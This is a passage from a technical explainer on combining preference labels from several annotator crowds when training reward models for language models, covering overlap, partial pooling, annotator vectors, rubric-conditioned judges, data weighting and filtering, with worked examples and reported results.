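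A modest number of mismatched pairs helps a lot. With about 3,000 of them in the training set (ρ = 0.9), the adversarial model's accuracy on mismatched pairs rises from 53.5% to 58.9%, which is more than half of the improvement from randomising the prompts completely.

The adversarial method improves most on the multihead model at ρ = 0.8 and 0.9, by about 2.6 points. It doesn't help at ρ = 1, because the objective and the prompt type always match in the training data. At ρ = 0.5, it still gains 0.8 points even though the two are unrelated, so part of its advantage may come from some other effect of the extra training term.

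The size of the drop at ρ = 1 is also uncertain. Crowdworkers supplied the original labels, and a language model supplied the counterfactual ones. Training at ρ = 1 included none of the language model's labels, so the change of labeller may have contributed to the drop.

### Why a source label cannot replace shared prompts

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar attribute the failure to a lack of overlap. Overlap means that every combination of the features that affect preferences has some chance of appearing under every standard. The condition applies to features such as a prompt's topic or an answer's completeness, rather than to exact texts, because hardly any exact text appears twice.

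An example shows why the condition matters. Ordinary prompts always come with a helpfulness rubric, and full answers score 2 points higher than refusals. Risky prompts always come with a harmlessness rubric, and refusals score 2 points higher. One explanation is that both rubrics favour full answers to ordinary prompts and refusals of risky ones. Another is that the helpfulness rubric always favours full answers and the harmlessness rubric always favours refusals. Both explanations fit every label equally well, but they make opposite predictions about a risky prompt judged for helpfulness. The source label can't help the model distinguish between them, because the prompt type already determines which rubric was used.

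More labels of the same kind don't help either. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example of developers who evaluate a system using only a language-model judge biased towards long answers. Extra scores from the judge make the biased estimate more precise without bringing it closer to what users want.

Each crowd therefore needs to label a random sample of the other crowd's prompts, or at least prompts of the same kind. This is especially important when people judge answers to their own questions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts who ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like jargon more than other users do. From their labels alone, a reward model cannot learn whether jargon suits experts or niche questions.

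Overlap is a matter of degree. In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar generated labels from a known reward that weighted truthfulness at ¼ and instruction following at ¾. They varied the correlation between the two qualities in the training pairs, then tested the models on pairs in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. Accuracy on those pairs fell from 64.5% with no correlation to 57.8% with a correlation of 0.9. On pairs resembling the training data, it fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. If quality differences are normally distributed, the two qualities conflict in just 14% of pairs at a correlation of 0.9, and those are the pairs that show how the annotators weigh them.

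### Partial pooling

A source with few labels cannot support a reward model of its own, but merging it completely with the others would hide its standard. Partial pooling is a compromise that gives source s a shared score plus a deviation:

r_s(x, y) = r₀(x, y) + d_s(x, y).

For each source, the training loss adds a penalty of λ × (size of d_s)². A very large λ shrinks the deviations to nearly zero, which amounts to plain pooling, while λ = 0 in effect gives each source a separate model.

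For example, suppose the shared score puts a full answer ahead of a short one by 0.85, which predicts that 70% of annotators prefer it. A small source prefers the full answer in only 30% of its labels. Fitted alone, that source would have a gap of −0.85, a deviation of −1.69 from the shared score. If the shared score stays fixed and the penalty is d², the best fit depends on how many labels the source has:

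| Labels from the source | Deviation | Gap for this source | Predicted preference for the full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.85 | 70% |
| 10 | −0.92 | −0.07 | 48% |
| 100 | −1.55 | −0.70 | 33% |
| 1,000 | −1.68 | −0.83 | 30% |

With ten labels from the source, the prediction falls from 70% to just below 50%, still well above the 30% in those labels. This caution is reasonable because an evenly split population would produce three or fewer votes for the full answer in about one in six samples of ten labels.

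Using the penalty d² is equivalent to assuming that deviations have a standard deviation of about 0.7. If sources usually differ by more than that, the penalty is too strong. A developer can choose λ by testing predictions on held-out labels from each source, though two or three sources give little evidence about how much a new one is likely to differ.

Partial pooling cannot make up for missing overlap. In the example with ordinary and risky prompts, a single rule for both rubrics needs no deviations, so it incurs a smaller penalty than two conflicting rules. The single rule may be correct, but the preference for it comes from the penalty rather than the labels.

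### Annotator vectors and low-rank rewards

Large crowds have too many annotators for each to have a separate deviation over all possible responses. Low-rank methods instead learn a few reward functions that everyone shares, and describe each annotator by a short vector of weights. In *LoRe* (2025), the reward for annotator u is a weighted sum:

r_u(x, y) = w_u1 × B₁(x, y) + … + w_uK × B_K(x, y).

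Suppose B₁ rewards detail and B₂ rewards caution, and response A scores 2 points higher than response B on detail but 1 point lower on caution. An annotator with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 prefers A by 1.4, while one with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 prefers B by 0.1. In practice, the model learns the shared functions during training, and they may not match qualities as easy to name as detail or caution.

For a new annotator, *LoRe* keeps the shared functions fixed and estimates only the weights, which takes far fewer labels than training a new reward model. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so each new person's reward is a weighted average of the existing functions. Someone whose standard lies outside the range of those functions gets the nearest mixture, however many labels they provide.

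Other methods differ mainly in how they estimate the vector. *CoPL* (2025) combines the vectors of known annotators whose preferences match the newcomer's labels, without further training. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) infers a probability distribution for the newcomer from a small set of labels and derives the weights from that distribution. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) separates what users share from where they disagree, which is close to the idea behind partial pooling.

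All these methods need annotator IDs during training. They also have the overlap problem, since an annotator who judged only cooking questions gives no direct evidence about how they would judge medical ones. Predicting their medical judgments requires assuming that people who agree about cooking also agree about medicine.

### Mixtures and ensembles without annotator IDs

Many released datasets have no IDs, so some researchers train several reward functions and let the data determine what each one represents. In a mixture of experts, a gating network uses the input to set how much each expert's reward counts. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used four experts to learn from people's comparisons of simulated robot movements. On six locomotion tasks, policies trained on the mixture's reward scored an average of 84.3, compared with 77.4 for policies trained on a single expert's reward.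 On five robot-arm tasks, the average rose only from 73.4% to 74.6%, and the mixture did worse on two of them.

The advantage of four experts over one grew with the number of annotators. With labels from 10 annotators, one expert did about as well as four, but with the same number of labels from 100 annotators, four did much better. Yuan and colleagues conclude that different experts learn different annotators' criteria.

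Two facts cast doubt on that explanation. The gating network takes the robot's movements as input, but not the annotator's identity, so if two annotators disagree about a pair, the model makes the same prediction for both. The model still produces a single score, so the Borda theorem still applies. The mixture was also less affected than a single expert by randomly reversed labels, which follow no criterion. Each additional 10% of reversed labels lowered the average locomotion score by 6.8 points with one expert and 3.4 with four. Some of the gain may therefore come from resistance to noise or from having more parameters.

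*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) trains an ensemble of reward functions whose votes match the annotators' votes, to preserve the annotators' disagreement. If 70% of annotators prefer response A to B, functions that rank A higher should hold about 70% of the ensemble's total weight. The method trains the first function on the vote shares and each later one on the remaining error, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error further.

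The number of reward functions needed provably depends on the accuracy required, not on the number of annotators. Reaching an average squared error of ε takes at most a number of functions proportional to 1/ε. In tests on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, ensembles of two to four functions often matched the vote shares better than any single function that casts its whole vote for one response. This is a weak baseline, because an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can predict a 70–30 split directly through the gap between two scores. The ensemble's real advantage is that each function can be used to train a separate policy with a consistent point of view.

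The functions in the ensemble need not correspond to real groups of people. If half of the annotators rank all responses in the reverse order of the other half, every pair splits 50–50, whatever the two orders are, so an ensemble can reproduce the splits perfectly with two opposite rankings that nobody holds. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this and aim only to match the vote shares. Their method also needs several labels per pair, which most preference datasets lack.

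### Reward models that read the rubric

Supplying the rubric as text lets a developer apply a standard that no annotator used. For *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) wrote 200 short principles, such as favouring clear language without jargon. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 150 of them and tested it on the other 50. The model takes a principle, a prompt and a list of responses, writes out its reasoning, and then scores and ranks the responses.

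| Model | Pairs ranked correctly under unseen principles |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% |
| *RewardAnything* | 81.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, its starting model | 71.3% |
| *RewardAnything* trained and tested without principles | 67.4% |
| Skywork reward model (8 billion parameters) | 63.0% |

Removing the principle lowers accuracy by 14.5 points. But a model that is never given the principle still gets two-thirds of the pairs right, presumably because some responses do well under almost any principle.

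The unseen principles were similar to the familiar ones. The same researchers wrote both sets, and both cover the same five categories: content, structure, tone, logic and style. Four language models, including GPT-4.1, produced the reference rankings by consensus, and human annotators only checked them. The scores therefore measure agreement with how those models applied each principle, which trained crowd workers might apply differently.

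Each principle also had its own set of responses, so the benchmark does not show whether a model would change its ranking of the same responses when the principle changes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on answers to health questions. It kept each answer fixed and reversed the criterion, so a judge following the rubric should reverse its verdict. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, did so for only 16.8% of answers by one language model and 32.2% of answers by another. The judge is small and dates from 2024, and another language model wrote the reversed criteria, some of which may have been faulty despite the researchers' manual check. Still, the result suggests that a rubric can have little effect on a model's verdicts.

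Newer judges are sensitive to details that shouldn't matter. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the criteria the same but reversed the numbers, so that 1 instead of 5 meant excellent. They then converted the scores back and compared them with the originals. Because judges don't always repeat their own scores, they also ran the original rubric twice. On news summaries, GPT-5.4 gave the same score 86% of the time when the original rubric was repeated and 82% when the numbers were reversed. For Gemma-4-31B, the figures were 98% and 81%. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, reversing the numbers lowered agreement by more than 2 points in 30 of the 35 judge-benchmark pairs.

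A developer who pools ratings from rubrics whose scales run in opposite directions should convert the ratings to one direction before training. Once a judge is in use, Kim and colleagues suggest scoring with the scale in both directions and averaging the results, which doubles the number of judge runs.

Models also have trouble with long descriptions of a standard. Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EVALUESTEER*, gave six models a profile of a fictional user, with about 200 statements of values and four of style, and asked which of two responses the user would prefer. The best models were right about 75% of the time. With only the relevant statements, accuracy was above 99%, but this was by design, since the researchers had kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly under those conditions. The gap still suggests that models struggle to find the part of a profile that applies.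 When values and style pointed to different responses, the models tended to follow style.

Judging several criteria together can also change the verdict on each one, a problem that *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls rubric interference. A developer can avoid it by scoring criteria one at a time and adding up the results. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula:

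r(x, y) = sum over k of w_k × s(c_k, x, y),

where s is the score on criterion c_k and w_k is its weight. Two sources that use the same criteria but rank their importance differently then differ only in their weights, which designers can read and change.

### Whose standard applies at use?

In plain pooling, dataset sizes determine how conflicts between standards are resolved. A conditioned model must instead be given a standard, c, each time it scores a response. If the designers have a single target standard, they can always supply that one, and the other sources serve only to train the parts of the network that all standards share.

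If the reward model is meant to serve people with different standards, the designers can let users choose a standard or infer it from a few labels. Inference is more reliable when users label pairs on which the standards conflict. Suppose two known standards conflict on 28% of pairs, and a new user follows one of them with a 5% error rate. Five random pairs have a 19% chance of including no conflict, in which case the user's labels don't help identify the standard. Five pairs on which the standards are known to conflict identify the right one more than 99% of the time, or 84% of the time if the user has a 30% error rate.

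*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a model that takes such labels as examples in its input, with no further training. One test reverses a known share of the examples and checks whether the model follows the reversed preference on the same share of new pairs.

When nothing is known about a user, the designers need a default standard. The average annotator vector is easy to use, but it reflects the make-up of the crowd, much as plain pooling does. Designers can instead average the scores under several standards, using weights they choose. If a full answer leads by 2 points under one standard and trails by 3 under another, equal weights put it behind by 0.5. This assumes that a point means the same under both standards, which may not hold, because score gaps tend to be larger for sources with more reliable annotators.

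Halpern and colleagues list three uses for an ensemble of policies. A system can show the user several answers or a merged consensus, use the policy that best fits the user's stated preferences, or pick a policy at random with probability proportional to its weight. Random choice preserves variety over many requests, but it is a poor way to decide whether to answer a dangerous one. The researchers note that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly sensitive questions. A developer could let users choose between long and short answers while applying one harmlessness standard to everyone.

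In some systems, the language model that acts as judge writes its own rubric for each prompt and so determines the standard. *RubricBench* (2026) lets developers compare these rubrics with human-written ones.

### Learning standards or memorising annotators

An annotator vector can improve accuracy without representing a standard. It might encode which topics the annotator asks about, or which language model wrote the responses they usually saw. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, found that reward models pick up such details even without annotator IDs. For each of two datasets, they trained the same model on 25 different subsets and compared its confidence in a pair's correct label with and without that pair in the training data. A large difference means the model memorised the pair.

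In PRISM, where 21 language models wrote the responses, which model wrote a response was one of the strongest predictors of memorisation. In the other dataset, Community Alignment, user characteristics were also important predictors, mainly because the reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Those users didn't differ noticeably from others in their English or their topics, but nearly all of them came from a second round of recruitment. The analysis shows associations, not causes, but it suggests that a reward model given a source label could use it as a proxy for the circumstances in which the data were collected.

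Testing on new pairs from annotators in the training data cannot rule this out, because the test data share the same circumstances. A better test is to swap the vectors of two annotators who worked under the same rubric. If the vectors represent the rubric, accuracy should hardly change. If accuracy falls sharply, the vectors contain something specific to each annotator, which could be their taste or the topics they usually label. To find out which, the developer can have each annotator label some of the other's prompts, then check whether the annotator's own vector still predicts their choices better than the other's vector does.

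## Choosing how much weight each source gets

A developer who trains one score for everyone can still control how much each source influences it through data weighting, which means multiplying the training loss of each example or source by a chosen or learned number. A pair with a weight of 0.5 counts half as much in training, and a pair with a weight of 0 has no effect. The right weight for an outside source depends on how far its labels differ from the target preferences and on how many target labels the developer already has.

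### Two crowds and one preference rate

Suppose a developer wants to know how often the target population prefers response A to response B, and has 100 labels from that population and 10,000 from another crowd. If opinion is fairly evenly split, a single label (1 for A, 0 for B) has a variance of about 0.25. The average of the 100 target labels then has a variance of 0.0025, or a typical error of 0.05. The average of the 10,000 outside labels has a variance of only 0.000025, but it estimates the other crowd's rate, which differs from the target rate by some bias b.

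If the outside source gets weight w and the target labels get 1 − w, the expected squared error of the weighted average is

(1 − w)² × 0.0025 + w² × (0.000025 + b²).

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight:

w = 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.000025 + b²).

| | Bias of 0.03 | Bias of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best weight for the outside source | 0.73 | 0.06 |
| Typical error, target labels only | 0.050 | 0.050 |
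| Typical error, best weight | 0.026 | 0.049 |
| Typical error, merging by size | 0.030 | 0.198 |

Weighting the sources by size gives the outside source a weight of 0.99. This is nearly harmless when its bias is small, but with a bias of 0.2 it makes the estimate four times worse than ignoring the outside source. The break-even point is a bias of about 0.05, the typical error of the target labels alone.

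Under the formula, the outside source is equivalent to 0.25 / (0.000025 + b²) target labels, where b is its bias. This comes to 270 labels when the bias is 0.03 and about 6 when it is 0.2. Another million outside labels would raise the 270 only to 278. In training, the developer would multiply the loss of each outside label by 0.027 in the first case and by about 0.0006 in the second.

In practice the developer doesn't know the bias. The gap between the two crowds' observed rates has a standard error of 0.05, so a developer with 100 target labels cannot distinguish a bias of 0.03 from none at all. Measuring the bias with a standard error of 0.01 would take about 3,300 target labels, which by themselves would estimate the target rate with an even smaller standard error. Underestimating the bias does more harm than overestimating it. A developer who assumes a bias of 0.03 when it is really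 0.2 gets a typical error of 0.147 instead of 0.049. Assuming 0.2 when the bias is really 0.03 gives a typical error of 0.047 instead of 0.026, which is still slightly better than using the target labels alone.

This simple case also leaves out most of what a reward model does. A source's bias varies between prompts, so a single weight for the whole source is a compromise. Several outside sources can have opposite biases that cancel, or they can share a bias that remains when they are pooled. The formula also omits two benefits of outside data, which covers prompts that the target labels miss and can help a network learn to recognise features, such as factual errors, that matter under almost any standard.

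### Weights set by size or by hand

Plain merging weights each source by its share of the pairs. Zeng and colleagues point out that difficulty also matters, because pairs that the model gets wrong produce larger gradients. A source that the model often gets wrong therefore affects the scores more than its size suggests.

If sources are simply merged, each one's weight depends on its size rather than on a decision about how much its raters' judgement should count. In 2023, Meta assembled 2.9 million comparisons for its language model Llama 2. Of these, 1.4 million were Meta's own, just over a million came from StackExchange, and 13,333 came from WebGPT. A plain merger would have given StackExchange 36% of the weight, 78 times as much as WebGPT.

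Meta chose its mixtures by hand after extensive experiments. It trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, so each mixture had to serve only one target. The helpfulness model used all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons plus an equal amount of other data, drawn from Meta's safety comparisons and the open datasets. The safety model used 90% safety data, drawn from Meta's comparisons and Anthropic's harmlessness set, and 10% helpfulness data. The helpfulness data was especially useful for pairs in which both responses were safe, where a safety standard gives little reason to prefer either.

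The safety model got 64.5% of pairs right on Meta's safety test and 56.2% on its helpfulness test. The helpfulness model got 62.8% and 63.2%, respectively. The small share of helpfulness data in the safety model's training was evidently not enough to teach it the helpfulness standard.

Meta saw no negative transfer from the open datasets, meaning that training on them did not make its reward models worse at judging Llama 2's responses. It kept the datasets, hoping the reward models would generalise better and be harder to exploit. But Meta had over a million comparisons of its own and trained models of up to 70 billion parameters, so its experience is weak evidence for a developer with a few thousand target labels and a small model.

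### Keeping only selected pairs

Filtering is data weighting in which every weight is 0 or 1. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained the same two language models on three collections of preference pairs: Preference 700K, the pooled set of eight sources; their own selection of seven public datasets, with 378,000 pairs; and a filtered version of that selection, with about 80,000. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench in 2024, overall and on its hardest chat questions.

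| Training data | 8B model, overall | 27B model, overall | 8B model, hard chat | 27B model, hard chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 86.9% | 88.1% | 67.3% | 71.7% |
| Own choice, unfiltered (378,000) | 91.8% | 92.6% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Own choice, filtered (80,000) | 92.5% | 93.8% | 87.3% | 91.4% |

Most of the improvement came from choosing different datasets, although Liu and colleagues summarise the result as quality over quantity. Filtering then removed almost four-fifths of the pairs and added only about a point, though matching the larger set's performance with so few pairs saves a lot of training.

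The filter involved many judgements about what counted as good data. About 93% of the unfiltered set was synthetic pairs from a series called Magpie, which the reward model ArmoRM had labelled. Liu and colleagues kept the 30% of maths and coding pairs that ArmoRM scored highest and 10% of the rest, and Magpie pairs still made up 73% of the final set. ArmoRM scored a small language model's responses higher than those of larger models, so Liu and colleagues subtracted 0.1 from the small model's scores, as one would correct for a lenient annotator. When they added a set of adversarial safety pairs, general accuracy fell by more than safety improved, so they kept only the safety pairs that an earlier version of their reward model already got right.

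Some training prompts overlapped with RewardBench. Removing the main group of them raised the scores slightly, to 93.1% and 94.3%, so leaked prompts don't explain the advantage over the pooled set. The developers may still have chosen data that suited the benchmark. Liu and colleagues later scored 96.8% with a 27-billion-parameter model and said it was unclear whether such scores reflected overfitting.

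*Skywork-Reward-V2*, published by the same group in 2025, supports that worry. It finds that as reward models' scores on RewardBench rise from about 80 to over 90, their scores on other benchmarks may rise, fall or stay the same. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can put content before style. On its hard pairs, the 27-billion-parameter model trained on the cleaned 80,000 pairs got 42.1% right, which is worse than guessing. InternLM2-20B-Reward, trained on 2.4 million pairs, scored four points lower on RewardBench but got 62.8% of these hard pairs right.

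The new report also revised the earlier lesson about dataset size, finding that more data helps if it is curated. The developers gathered 40 million public preference pairs and kept 26 million after curation. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on those pairs averaged 85.8% over seven benchmarks, against 73.8% for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. In an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve the reward model beyond its starting level, while adding curated pairs kept improving it.

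Annotators first verified a small "gold" set of pairs, and language models labelled other pairs after seeing similar gold examples. The developers then kept public pairs whose labels agreed with a reward model trained on the gold set and with at least one other judge. In a test of the human step, the average score rose from the starting model's 71.0 to 71.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the responses, to 72.1 when they also had guidelines for each pair, and to 74.2 when they had search engines, code execution and other tools as well. The gain of 0.4 may be due to chance, because the three sets of pairs already differed by up to 0.6 points before the test.

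The developers also took pairs from the discarded 14 million, swapped the preferred and rejected responses, and added them back, which raised the average from 85.8% to 88.6%. Like reversing an annotator's labels, this helps only where the original labels were wrong.

### Setting weights from gradients

Hand-set mixtures and filters take many trial runs. Zeng and colleagues propose an algorithm called MORE (multi-objective reward learning), which sets the weights of the sources afresh at every training step:

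1. Draw a batch with the same number of pairs from each source. They used 16 pairs from each of five sources.
2. For each source, calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the reward head, the final layer that turns the network's representation of a response into a score.
3. Find the weights λ₁, …, λ_K, none negative and adding up to 1, that make the combined gradient as short as possible. In symbols, they minimise ‖λ₁g₁ + … + λ_K g_K‖².
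4. Update the whole network using the weighted sum of the sources' losses.

Each gradient is like an arrow showing how a source would change the head, with a longer arrow for a bigger change. The weights make the combined arrow as short as possible, so a small step along it never increases any source's loss on the current batch. If two arrows are at right angles and one is three times as long, the source with the shorter arrow gets a weight of 0.9 and the other gets 0.1. If the arrows are equally long and point in exactly opposite directions, each source gets 0.5 and the head does not move.

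The idea is that a reward model trained on several sources learns a shared reward plus a "drift" towards each source's peculiarities. Zeng and colleagues expect the weights to reduce the drift and preserve the shared reward. They compared MORE with plain pooling on the five datasets from their cross-tests. The table below shows accuracy averaged over the five test sets. These averages are recalculated from the individual accuracies because some of the published averages don't match them.

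| Starting model | Accuracy: separate models | Accuracy: plain pooling | Accuracy: MORE | Calibration error: separate models | Calibration error: plain pooling | Calibration error: MORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 65.5% | 62.6% | 63.3% | 0.036 | 0.054 | 0.036 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 65.4% | 64.0% | 64.0% | 0.034 | 0.046 | 0.037 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 69.4% | 70.1% | 70.3% | 0.033 | 0.057 | 0.046 |
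| LLaMA 2 13B | 70.9% | 70.9% | 70.3% | 0.028 | 0.056 | 0.050 |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that larger models handle diverse preferences better. The accuracies support this, since pooling lowers the smallest model's accuracy by 2.9 points but doesn't lower that of the two largest. The larger models also come from a different family, so size may not be the only reason. Accuracy on WebGPT, the smallest source, rose nearly 5 points when either LLaMA model was trained on the pooled data, as expected for a source with few labels. But the calibration error from plain pooling doesn't shrink as models grow.

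MORE lowers the calibration error at every model size, but the reduction is smallest for the largest model, which also loses 0.6 points of accuracy. All these comparisons used 40,000 pairs per source, repeating the smaller sources to reach that number, so the baseline gave each source equal weight. Merging by size would have given Summarize 43% of the weight and WebGPT 8%, and the experiments don't show how MORE compares with that.

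#### Do gradients that agree show shared values?

MORE's calibration improved most on the helpful and harmless halves of HH-RLHF. With the 7-billion-parameter model, its calibration error was 0.0080 on helpfulness, less than half that of plain pooling, and 0.0206 on harmlessness, about half. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to all five datasets sharing these two preferences. That is hard to accept for harmlessness, because it conflicted with the other four sources in their own cross-tests.

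A simpler explanation is that MORE minimizes the length of the combined gradient, so it changes the head less and leaves smaller gaps between scores. On helpfulness pairs that the 7-billion-parameter model ranked correctly, the unusually large gaps averaged 0.81 with MORE and 1.05 with plain pooling. Smaller gaps make an overconfident model better calibrated whether or not the sources agree. Dividing the plain model's scores by a constant chosen on held-out data would show how much of the improvement comes from smaller gaps.

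Zeng and colleagues also used each reward model to pick the best of four answers per prompt, then fine-tuned a chatbot on the chosen answers. They report better results with MORE and attribute them to its lower calibration error. But the choice depends only on the order of the scores, so any real improvement must come from differences in how the models rank the answers.

Even perfect agreement between gradients would be ambiguous. Two groups of annotators can produce gradients that move the head in the same direction because both groups favor longer responses, which the people collecting the data may not want. Groups with identical values can also produce orthogonal gradients because one judged recipes and the other judged proofs.

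The algorithm can favour a source that disagrees with the others. If three sources have gradients of equal size, two pointing in one direction and the third in the opposite direction, the shortest combined gradient gives the third source half of the weight. This protects a minority standard better than plain pooling does, but it also protects an outdated rubric, and MORE cannot distinguish the two because it has no target labels.

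### Learning weights from a small target set

In October 2026, Driss and colleagues at Hiddenweights and Arena published a method that does use target labels. They define the value of a training pair by how it changes the finished model's loss on a small set of trusted target pairs.

In a single training step, a training pair with weight w and gradient g changes the model by −η × w × g, where η is the learning rate. If the target loss has gradient h, a small increase in w changes that loss at the rate −η × (g · h). The pair should therefore get more weight if g and h point in similar directions, and less if they point in opposite directions. MORE compares the sources' gradients with one another, whereas this method compares each pair's gradient with the target's.

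Over many steps, a pair's influence also depends on everything the model learns afterwards. Driss and colleagues therefore trace the target loss back through a long stretch of training. The resulting derivative, called a metagradient, tells them how the loss would respond to a small change in each pair's weight. The full procedure is:

1. Give every training pair a weight of 1.
2. Train the reward model on the weighted pairs for one segment, typically 5% to 10% of a full run.
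3. Calculate the metagradient of the target loss for every pair's weight.
4. Raise the weights that would lower the target loss and cut those that would increase it, but never below zero.
5. Train the next segment with the new weights. After a full run, reset the model, keep the weights and start again.

Driss and colleagues got much worse results when they shortened their segments to a single step, which is as far ahead as earlier methods looked. They suggest this partly explains why some earlier studies found little benefit from reweighting.

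#### Science and coding preferences

In their main test of adapting to a new domain, Driss and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on the 155,000 Arena comparisons. With equal weights, its log loss on the 6,796 held-out science, mathematics and coding pairs was 0.663. Guessing would score 0.693, so the model had learned almost nothing about these judgements from ordinary users' preferences. With learned weights, the loss fell to 0.557. Log loss doesn't show how much of the gain comes from ranking more pairs correctly and how much from better-sized gaps between the two responses' scores.

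Weighting also beat filtering. The best filter used TRAK, a method that estimates each training pair's contribution to the target loss, and kept the most useful pairs. Its loss was 0.619, compared with 0.578 for weighting in the same experiment. When the researchers kept only the top 10% of pairs by any of three such estimates, the loss was between 1.02 and 1.76, far worse than guessing. The shorter response had won in 81% of the pairs kept by one of these filters, compared with 40% of the full data, which may have taught the model to prefer shorter responses.

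#### Mixing human and synthetic labels

In another test, the researchers had Google's Gemini 3 Flash relabel the Arena pairs. Its labels matched the users' choices 68% of the time. They then trained reward models on 45,000 human labels, on 110,000 Gemini labels for other pairs, and on both sets together. The target was a set of difficult, specialised prompts from Arena.

When every label had equal weight, the human labels alone gave the lowest loss and the Gemini labels alone the highest. Adding the Gemini labels to the human ones did not help, even though it more than tripled the data. This resembles the calculation for two crowds, since Gemini's labels got 71% of the total weight. With learned weights, Gemini's labels alone gave a loss much closer to that of the human labels, and combining the two sources worked better than using either alone. The test set had only 547 pairs, so small differences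 between the models could be due to chance.

The researchers also mixed in 10,000 comparisons that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or manipulators. The weights on these comparisons fell during training, although the method had no information about which pairs had been flagged. In almost all the mixtures, weighting reversed the damage they had caused.

#### Should target pairs go into training instead?

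A developer with a few thousand target pairs can train on all of them, use all of them to learn weights, or split them between the two. Driss and colleagues compared these options using science and coding pairs as the target and 33,000 Arena comparisons as the base. Using 250 target pairs to learn weights and training on the rest gave the lowest test loss at all four target set sizes, from about 1,700 pairs to 6,796. A few hundred trusted pairs were enough to learn the weights, and the rest were more useful as training data.

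The comparison did not include a fixed, higher weight for all target pairs, which is what the formula for two crowds would suggest. It would be much cheaper and might capture some of the gain. (Training on the target pairs last is another alternative.)

Driss and colleagues also analyse a simplified case to explain why weighting can beat training on all the source data and then on target data. The model is a linear regression with more features than target examples, and the source's labels are wrong on half of the inputs. A model trained on all the source data learns to rely on irrelevant features, and there are too few target examples to correct this afterwards. Selecting source examples by their effect on the target loss can pick out the half with correct labels, and the error then falls to zero as the source grows.

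The proof assumes that the selection finds the best possible subset, which real training may not do. It also requires a source whose labels are partly right. If a crowd's rubric reverses the target preference on every risky request, non-negative weights cannot recover that preference from those labels and can at most exclude them.

#### Weighting rules and larger models

Weights learned separately for each pair cannot be applied to new data, and learning them requires several full training runs. Driss and colleagues therefore also trained a weighting rule, which represents the prompt and the two responses as 4,608 numbers, multiplies each by a learned coefficient, adds a constant, and converts the total into a positive weight. The rule has 4,609 parameters regardless of the number of pairs, and it worked about as well as separate weights.

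The researchers learned both kinds of weights with the 0.5-billion-parameter model and reused them to train models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The learned weights beat equal weights at every size. The rule still helped when they learned it on fewer than a third of the Arena pairs and applied it to the full dataset. A compute-intensive search on a small model can therefore produce weights for several larger ones, at least within the same family, since all of these models were versions of Qwen2.5.

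The rule takes the text of a pair as input, but not who labelled it. A developer pooling several crowds could add the source as another input, so that the rule could learn to give more weight to one crowd on mathematics and another on safety. Driss and colleagues did not test this.

#### Who defines the target

The learned weights are only as good as the target set. Qualified annotators and automatic checks supplied the science and coding labels, but Arena's users supplied the labels for the set of difficult, specialised prompts that Arena calls "Expert". Tuning the weights on this set brings the reward model closer to the preferences of people who ask hard questions, which may not match what an expert would approve.

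How well source weights work depends on the measure used to tune them as well as on the labels. In one experiment, Driss and colleagues wanted a reward model whose average scores ranked language models in the same order as Arena's voters did. Tuning the weights to lower the loss on target pairs raised the rank correlation from 0.54 to 0.57, while tuning them for the ranking itself raised it to 0.63. Both models trained on the same comparisons with the same Bradley-Terry loss.

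Small target sets are also easy to overfit. With 155,000 adjustable weights and 3,000 target pairs from the "Expert" set, the first few updates lowered the loss on new pairs, but later ones raised it while the loss on the target pairs kept falling. The researchers used another 100 pairs to decide when to stop. Developers need to set aside some trusted labels for deciding when to stop and others for the final test.

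The mix of prompts in the target set also acts as a set of weights. If 2% of the target pairs involve risky requests, those requests count for 2% when the method values the training data. Because the two halves of HH-RLHF conflict, a target set of only helpfulness pairs would tend to push the weights of the harmlessness data towards zero. The target loss would keep improving while the reward model got worse at judging dangerous requests.

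## Training on sources in sequence

A developer can also control a source's influence through its place in the training order. Every training step starts from the parameters that earlier data produced, so the same pairs in a different order can give a different reward model. Developers usually train on large outside sources first and on the target labels last.

### How later labels overwrite earlier ones

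Suppose 80% of source A's annotators prefer response x to response y, but only 30% of source B's do. A reward model that has fully learned A's labels puts x ahead by 1.39. In a simplified model where this gap is the only adjustable number, each label from B changes it by

learning rate × (label − predicted probability),

where the label is 1 for x and 0 for y. After 100 labels from B at a learning rate of 0.01, the predicted preference for x typically drops from 80% to 72%. At a learning rate of 0.1 it drops to 35%, close to B's own 30%. Random mixing of equal numbers of labels would settle near 55%.

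A real network shares its parameters between all pairs, so training on B can also change scores for prompts that only A covered. Sometimes the developer wants this. If A followed an outdated rubric, B should replace A's standard, ideally without erasing useful skills the network learned from A, such as spotting factual errors.

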